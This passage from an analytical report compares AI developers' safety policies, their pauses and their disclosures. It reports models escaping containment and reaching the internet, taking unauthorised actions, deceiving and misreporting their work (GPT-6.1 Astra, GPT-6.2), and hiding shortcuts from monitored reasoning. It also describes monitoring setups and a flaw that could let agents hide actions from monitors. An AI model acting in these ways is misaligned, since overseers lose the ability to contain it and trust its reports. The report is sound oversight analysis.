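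However, people who relied on the old promise lost a commitment they could test. An employee or regulator needed to know only what Anthropic's model could do and whether Anthropic's safeguards met the standard. Appendix A depends on the abilities and safeguards of other companies, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

That admission matters because Appendix A requires a delay only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. If the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be, Anthropic doesn't have to delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to another developer that had passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so unclear evidence would have meant a pause.

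The old exception also weakens the stated reason for the change. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a reckless rival was pulling ahead, which is the danger version 3.0 describes. Anthropic added in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". Dropping the pause therefore made the most difference where no such rival existed or where Anthropic could not tell, and Appendix A fills only part of that gap. The change went further than its reason required, because Anthropic could have kept the promise, with its exception, and still avoided a pointless pause. It is fair to doubt, though, that the company would have kept to the pause under real pressure.

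### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

Other companies have kept their commitments to halt but allow rivals' conduct to weaken them. Writing in October 2025, before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Williams and colleagues found that the policies of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

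OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
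- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- it shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a fair reading of the clause, but it omits the conditions. The clause also applies more broadly than Fortune reported, since a rival need only have developed the system, not released it. It could also affect the development halt, because a lower standard for safeguards is quicker to specify.

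OpenAI's requirements stay as they are if it can't confirm what a competitor has done. On paper, this makes OpenAI's clause stricter than Anthropic's Appendix A.

Under their policies, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison with other models earlier, when they decide how dangerous their own model is. Under Meta's 2025 wording, a model reached the Critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model would no longer meet that condition once a rival had released an equally capable one. The same could happen at Microsoft, whose baseline includes other companies' downloadable models, and at Amazon, which considers whether a model provides help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools". In these cases the halt might never begin. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, but a company that gives its model a lower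 rating isn't relaxing any, so it may not have to announce the change.

Google DeepMind applies the comparison mainly to security. In February 2025, it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. However, it could still accept weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection.

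Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind such clauses, that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model instead, but they doubt that companies can apply the clauses reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model was as capable, that its safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add to the total risk. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had not determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, which makes them look more careless than they are.

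Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. To see how much the first condition matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's safeguards stop 50% of would-be attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. Of 1,000 attackers, 700 use the rival's model, while the other 300 have never heard of it and try OpenAI's.

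| OpenAI's safeguards | Get help from the rival's model | Get help from OpenAI's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 99% | 350 | 3 | 353 |
| Relaxed to stop 60% | 350 | 120 | 470 |

The relaxed safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's, but a third more attackers would get help. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's therefore does little by itself to limit how far it can relax them. The condition about overall risk is the main limit, and it is also the hardest to verify.

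The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. An attacker who already has one dangerous model may gain little from another, but each uncontrolled model is a separate source of danger. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, ten together have about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Williams and colleagues add that such models might also make each other's behaviour worse. Even if a competitor clause is defensible for biological misuse, it may therefore be unsuitable for misalignment, yet OpenAI's covers all of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement.

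Williams and colleagues also warn that one company's lapse could lead the others to lower their standards, either suddenly or gradually as the baseline shifts. They compare this to an aircraft manufacturer asking a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people. Boards also have liability to consider, because a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then weakened the protection will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

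### A rival three months behind

A hypothetical case shows how much the policies differ. Suppose a model still in training crosses the highest threshold in its developer's policy (for Anthropic, the threshold for automated AI research). The developer needs two months to specify adequate safeguards, including security against theft, and another ten to build them. A rival will reach the same level in three months and release its model with weak safeguards.

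The table is based on the policy wording that METR excerpted in December 2025, except for Anthropic's entry, which uses version 3.4 of its policy. The last column shows how the rival's release might change the result.

| Company | Must it stop training? | Must it hold back release? | Possible effect of the rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably not | Probably not | None; a careless rival triggers no delay |
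| OpenAI | Yes, for about two months; after that, if interim safeguards are insufficient | Yes, until it has sufficiently minimised the risk | Lower requirements, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Only if it finds the risk unacceptable | Yes, until it approves a safety case | Weaker security may be acceptable |
| Meta | Yes, for about two months | Yes, until safeguards reduce the risk | The model may no longer count as Critical |
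| Microsoft | Yes, for about a year | Yes, for about a year | A lower rating, especially if the rival publishes its weights |
| Amazon | No | Yes, for about a year | The model may no longer cross the threshold |
| xAI | No | Only until its benchmark scores pass | None stated |
| G42 | Yes, until security is adequate | It must restrict deployment | None stated |
| Magic | Yes, "in the worst case" | Yes, for wide release | None stated |
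| Naver | No | Yes, until safeguards prove effective | None stated |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | No stated halt | None stated |
| Cohere | No stated halt | No stated halt | None stated |

What Anthropic would have to do depends on the word "soon". If three months counts as "soon", the rival will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first scenario to apply. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to delay, but for three months at most, because its lead would then be gone. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause for the full year, unless it decided that the rival was about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards and used the exception.

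OpenAI and Meta could both end their explicit development halts after two months, before the rival had caught up. For OpenAI, much would then depend on whether temporary safeguards were good enough for it to continue training. OpenAI could not use its competitor clause until the rival had developed its model, and it would still have to confirm how weak the rival's protections were.

Microsoft's wording produces the longest stop, provided the company does not lower the model's rating after the rival's release. G42 is nearly as strict on security, and Williams and colleagues did not identify a competitor clause in its policy. Most people would not expect either company to make the firmest promise, but a company can more easily promise to stop if it is less likely to reach the threshold first.

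If a careful rival could make a strong argument that its model was safe, and no other competitor was close, Anthropic would have to match the rival's protections and might have to delay for the whole year. OpenAI could not use its competitor clause, because the rival's safeguards would be comparable to OpenAI's.

The result also changes if both companies have the same policy. If two developers were three months apart and each was a year away from adequate safeguards, both would have to stop under Microsoft's policy. Both could continue under Anthropic's, because neither could make the strong argument that would oblige the other to wait.

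## Checking what companies did when thresholds were near

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work or held back models in 2025 and 2026, but their policies required few of these decisions. Most followed a security incident or managers' judgement that a model was not yet good enough. The main exception is OpenAI's handling of Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave | Did its policy require this? |
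|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | It could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed a downloadable model | More safety tests | The tests, but not the length of the delay |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | No |
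| July 2026 | OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure | No |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's abilities | Only for Astra, if at all |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out the Critical level | Yes |
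| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents during tests | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Arguably |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment | No |

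### Anthropic's stronger safeguards and restricted release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so the safeguards were obligatory, although Anthropic presented them as a precaution. Anthropic did not have to halt anything because it had the protections ready.

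Anthropic had prepared well in advance. In October 2024, it outlined four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower checks of completed conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It called the outline non-binding.

Anthropic had also just made the security standard easier to meet. Under version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, the standard did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by insiders compromised by a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone. It described the change as minor. Anyone who compared the release only with the text in force would conclude that Anthropic had complied, and would miss the change. Outsiders could test the misuse filters by trying to get around them,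 but they had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its security.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it neither required this restriction nor set a condition for lifting it. Version 3.1, which took effect that month, only clarified that the company was free to take such measures. Anthropic released a safer version of the model in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

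Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's reason for the restriction. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI often gave notice that a threshold was near. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described the safeguards and expert testing it was adding. In December 2025, it warned that its next models would probably reach High for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI also announced an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders. It was already making developers apply for access to Aardvark, its tool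 for finding security gaps.

A delay in July 2025 is harder to interpret because safety may not have been the only reason for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests and that OpenAI could not take it back once it was released. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to assess a model before such a release. But Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that this was at least the second postponement, and that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, said the team needed more time to perfect the model.

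### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it said it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI did not argue, as a company could, that failing to rule out a level is different from reaching it. Axios reported that the framework required the resulting slowdown, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about its plans.

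OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the weights. Other work continued under monitoring. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks and begun to implement them, and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

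It is unclear whether OpenAI had finished defining those requirements by 7 August. If it had not, the framework, read literally, required it to stop all further development of Astra until it had. But the same clause would have let development resume once the requirements were written down, whereas OpenAI kept workloads on hold until they met the requirements in practice. OpenAI's halt may therefore have been narrower than the framework required at first, but it was stricter later.

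From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would require extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Unlike a temporary pause, the monitoring takes up computing power for as long as the model runs.

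### The two-week pause and the run on hold

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on all its latest models intended for deployment, not only Astra. It cited the Astra finding and a July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework does not generally require a pause after an incident, so OpenAI could choose whether to pause training of the models that had not reached a threshold.

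The company did not give exact dates for the pause. Altman had already said in late July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that was the same pause, it began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so the threshold cannot have triggered it.

On 18 August, when OpenAI described the two-week pause, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, to study the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The framework did not clearly require this delay either, since a planned run has not yet produced a model that could reach a threshold.

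The paused run had probably resumed by the end of the month. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI restarted "a large reinforcement-learning run" on 28 August, after adding new requirements for training environments, though this may have been a different run. Stricter training environments address containment, but OpenAI had also promised more evidence of alignment, and the reported reason for restarting does not include any.

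Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed complaints from online commenters that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's security work. Some also suspected that a company might use safety to explain a disappointing training run. There is no particular reason to think OpenAI did so, as it had a serious incident and a dangerous new model to deal with. But the commenters were right that outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a pause caused by a disappointing training run. Altman also said that the pause would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon, so the next launch date could not show whether the pause had slowed the company down.

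### Releasing a Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the company considers the safeguards sufficient.

The evidence for the rating was strong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the browser's protective sandbox. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

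OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days. The general version helps with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a group of testers, and planned to extend access for defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that its safeguards could also flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the task had nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

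In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but it is not obviously enough for a model this capable. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses account limits, misuse checks and monitoring, so the true risk could be much lower. The framework gives no figure for how low the risk must be.

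Outsiders had more to examine than they did during the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The institute also assessed how well people can monitor the model. But OpenAI still decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Pauses prompted by what models did

Capability thresholds are meant to warn a company before a model causes trouble, but several of the pauses in 2026 began only after a model had misbehaved.

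The earliest case arose in OpenAI's internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that limited use by its staff had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. The Preparedness Framework treated long-range autonomy only as an area for study and set no threshold for it that could have required a pause. A company that tested its models just as the framework asked could have missed the problem.

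Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents that the company reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

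Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy did not require the pause, because its two commitments to delay apply only to models over the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic had not yet declared crossed. Despite the pause, the company finished three models between July and October. Anthropic may well have been right to pause, but outsiders could not have deduced from the policy alone that it should.

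OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a gap in network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. This was an early test of OpenAI's August rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its deadline by around two hours.

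The wider pause covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause on Friday 25 September, hours after it disclosed other incidents. But OpenAI later said that training had resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which means the pause began on 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident. The public therefore seems to have learned of the pause five days after it began.

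OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It tested its defences by giving teams of AI agents code and hints and having them try to escape. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

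That is better evidence than OpenAI gave for the August restart, because it describes a test, its results and the repairs. However, the word "trivially" means that the account does not rule out a harder route. OpenAI also did not publish it until 23 October, three weeks after resuming. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

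If the model was at the Critical level, the framework arguably required this second pause. It requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the model's getting through the network restrictions is good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI reportedly paused because containment had failed, a reason that applies whatever the model's rating.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism is fair, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to pause and resume.

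### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

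The model had these faults but had also become less likely to abandon a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but still respects the limits of its task.

The framework did not require OpenAI to shelve the model for these reasons, because it has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. Jain referred instead to the company's own standard for safety and alignment. This is probably the best example of a company being more careful than its policy required, since OpenAI gave up a finished product weeks before its launch. It is also difficult to check, because outsiders could not test the unreleased model.

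OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, on 17 November. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the problem. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it failed to report honestly on its work. The new models' lapses may have been milder, but outsiders can't tell why GPT-6.2 passed and GPT-6.1 failed because there is no published standard.

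### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling of the rate of progress can be enough to meet the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

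Declaring the threshold met before current models had clearly reached it was cautious, but the declaration did not automatically stop anything, because the policy's commitments to delay also require evidence about rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to establish. Showing that every close competitor had strong safety measures would probably be even harder.

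The declaration matters more for disclosure, because a highly capable model can trigger outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. But these rules apply to particular models, and Anthropic based its declaration partly on models it had not yet built, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days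 before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The timing makes a link with the threshold plausible, but the delay was discretionary. Anthropic's policy says only that the company "would strongly consider" pausing when no rule requires it to. Amodei also called for rules that would block training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety had kept up. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule from its own policy in February because it did not want to be the only company bound by one.

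The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that research can continue while a large training run waits, so the run may start later but with better methods.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because rivals are so close, and he and the forecast could both be right. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead but barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A board member should ask whether a delay is meant to change the company's lead or that arrival date. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

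Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started the run in November. METR's staff inside the company may be able to, depending on how much of its training plans they can see. Everyone else can check in January whether Anthropic starts the run or extends the delay, and what evidence it gives.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to Nolan, Anthropic was the second of the leading AI labs, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training. By that count, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not announced a pause by 2 September 2026. They could have paused without telling anyone, and a company whose models stayed below its thresholds would have had no duty to pause.

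To show that Meta breached its policy, a critic would need evidence that it released a model, or kept developing one, when the policy required a halt. Moving fast is not in itself a breach, so the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* does not establish one.

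## Comparing what companies disclose

Most evidence of such a breach would have to come from the companies themselves. They decide whether to describe a test, an unreleased model or an accident, and outsiders often learn of these events months later. Anthropic and OpenAI make the most detailed promises about what they will publish, but these promises have several gaps.

| Kind of information | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (15 April 2025) |
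|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | New text by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes | Published with a change log |
| Test results | In risk reports, every three to six months | With each major deployment |
| Safeguards | In risk reports, with later departures from what Anthropic described | For models at the High level or above |
| Models used only internally | If their misalignment or research risks significantly exceed earlier ones | No regular publication |
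| Incidents | No separate promise | No separate promise |
| Breaches of the policy | Anthropic "may" announce serious ones | OpenAI investigates, but does not promise to publish |

OpenAI bases its decisions on two internal documents, which both go to its Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report gives the test results and an argument about which thresholds the model has reached. The Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI publishes a summary, usually in the system card, covering the scope of the testing, the results for each risk it tracks and the reasons for deployment. It may redact or condense this material to protect safety or its intellectual property.

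OpenAI ties publication to deployment, so readers get the evidence when they can start using a model, and they may get nothing about a model that stays inside the company. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the framework did not require it to publish the test results behind that decision. Anthropic also publishes system cards, but it issues its risk reports on a regular schedule, and they can cover models it never releases.

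Google DeepMind also publishes system cards, which it calls model cards. Since version 2 of its framework, from February 2025, the company has aimed to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This could alert the authorities before a launch, but the public might not hear of it.

### System cards that came late

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. That first card included little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google had called the March release experimental, which is a weak excuse for the delay because the public could already use the model. xAI took longer, launching Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card and publishing one 42 days later, on 20 August.

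By November 2025, both companies were publishing model documentation more promptly. Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on its Frontier Safety Framework tests, and xAI released Grok 4.1 with a model card. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it.

A model card published on time can still omit the most important information. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, gives an unusually useful account of a training error in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this was a misleading sign of improvement because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

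Developers often monitor a model by reading its reasoning, so a reviewer needs to know whether training has taught the model to leave things out. Benchmark scores would not have revealed this. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and other developers can learn from the mistake without repeating it.

### How Anthropic's risk reports work

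A risk report describes the position on a particular day, called the coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic's policy sets out the steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the models in use on the coverage date and draft the report. They must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
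3. Anthropic prepares a public version. It may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons, because the list is not exhaustive. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.
4. If external review is compulsory, Anthropic sends the report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

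Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier. The next is due by 14 February 2027. If the company had begun using a new model internally on 16 July, the August report could have omitted it, and the next report might not have come out until almost seven months after that use began.

Anthropic has a rule meant to prevent delays in disclosing the risks of internal models. It must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analysed. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a reviewer should ask when staff began using the model and when the company assessed it.

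Anthropic's policy requires external review of a report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it is over the company's automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

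Both conditions must hold, so Anthropic could black out most of a report on a model below the threshold without having to send it to anyone. The trust can request a review in any case, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so by the time of the August report.

The rules for a compulsory review are strong. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve it. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the redactions as well as the argument, and may criticise the company publicly if they keep its confidential information secret. The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and so whether these rules apply.

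### What the August report revealed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contained several admissions that outsiders could hardly have discovered. One was that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. Contractors had 133 million chats without the filters, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

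The fault dated from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed a model with these filters and appeared to have its safeguards ready on time. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging of alerts, so nobody saw a warning. About 50,000 contractors recruited by outside firms were in the affected pool, and many of those firms could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

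Anthropic later had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search the 133 million exchanges for high-risk biological content. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Nobody could read all the exchanges, so this result is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 flagged the dangerous ones.

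Anthropic raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. It also considered it more likely that similar faults remained undiscovered. Anthropic found the fault only after publishing the February report, so even a candid report gave readers no reason to suspect that safeguards it described were not working.

Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The disclosure was useful because anyone who followed only product launches would have underestimated what Anthropic's staff could already use. But it was soon out of date. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 between August and October, too late for the August report to include either as a finished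 model.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the section on misalignment, with access to much of the company's internal messages, documents and code. In its 24-minute review, the model described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally. But it objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because the passage omitted that a system for excluding certain data from training had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research. This criticism was specific enough for staff to check. The model's approval is very weak evidence, though, because the section was partly about whether Mythos 5 itself could be trusted.

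### How the August report stood up to METR's review

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and a large amount of internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

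*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but had "not yet" doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor had plausibly exceeded two.

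METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In Anthropic's example, a doubling raises a year's gain from ninefold to 81-fold. An acceleration of 1.97 would raise it to about 76-fold (9^1.97 ≈ 76), and no available measurement could reliably distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold.

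The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. Anthropic gave a firm "not yet" on a question it privately considered open. The uncertainty mattered at that point on the scale because, if the factor was two and AI had plausibly caused much of the increase, a model might count as highly capable, which is one of the two conditions for compulsory review.

Anthropic said in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings, so a reviewer should read them alongside the safety documents.

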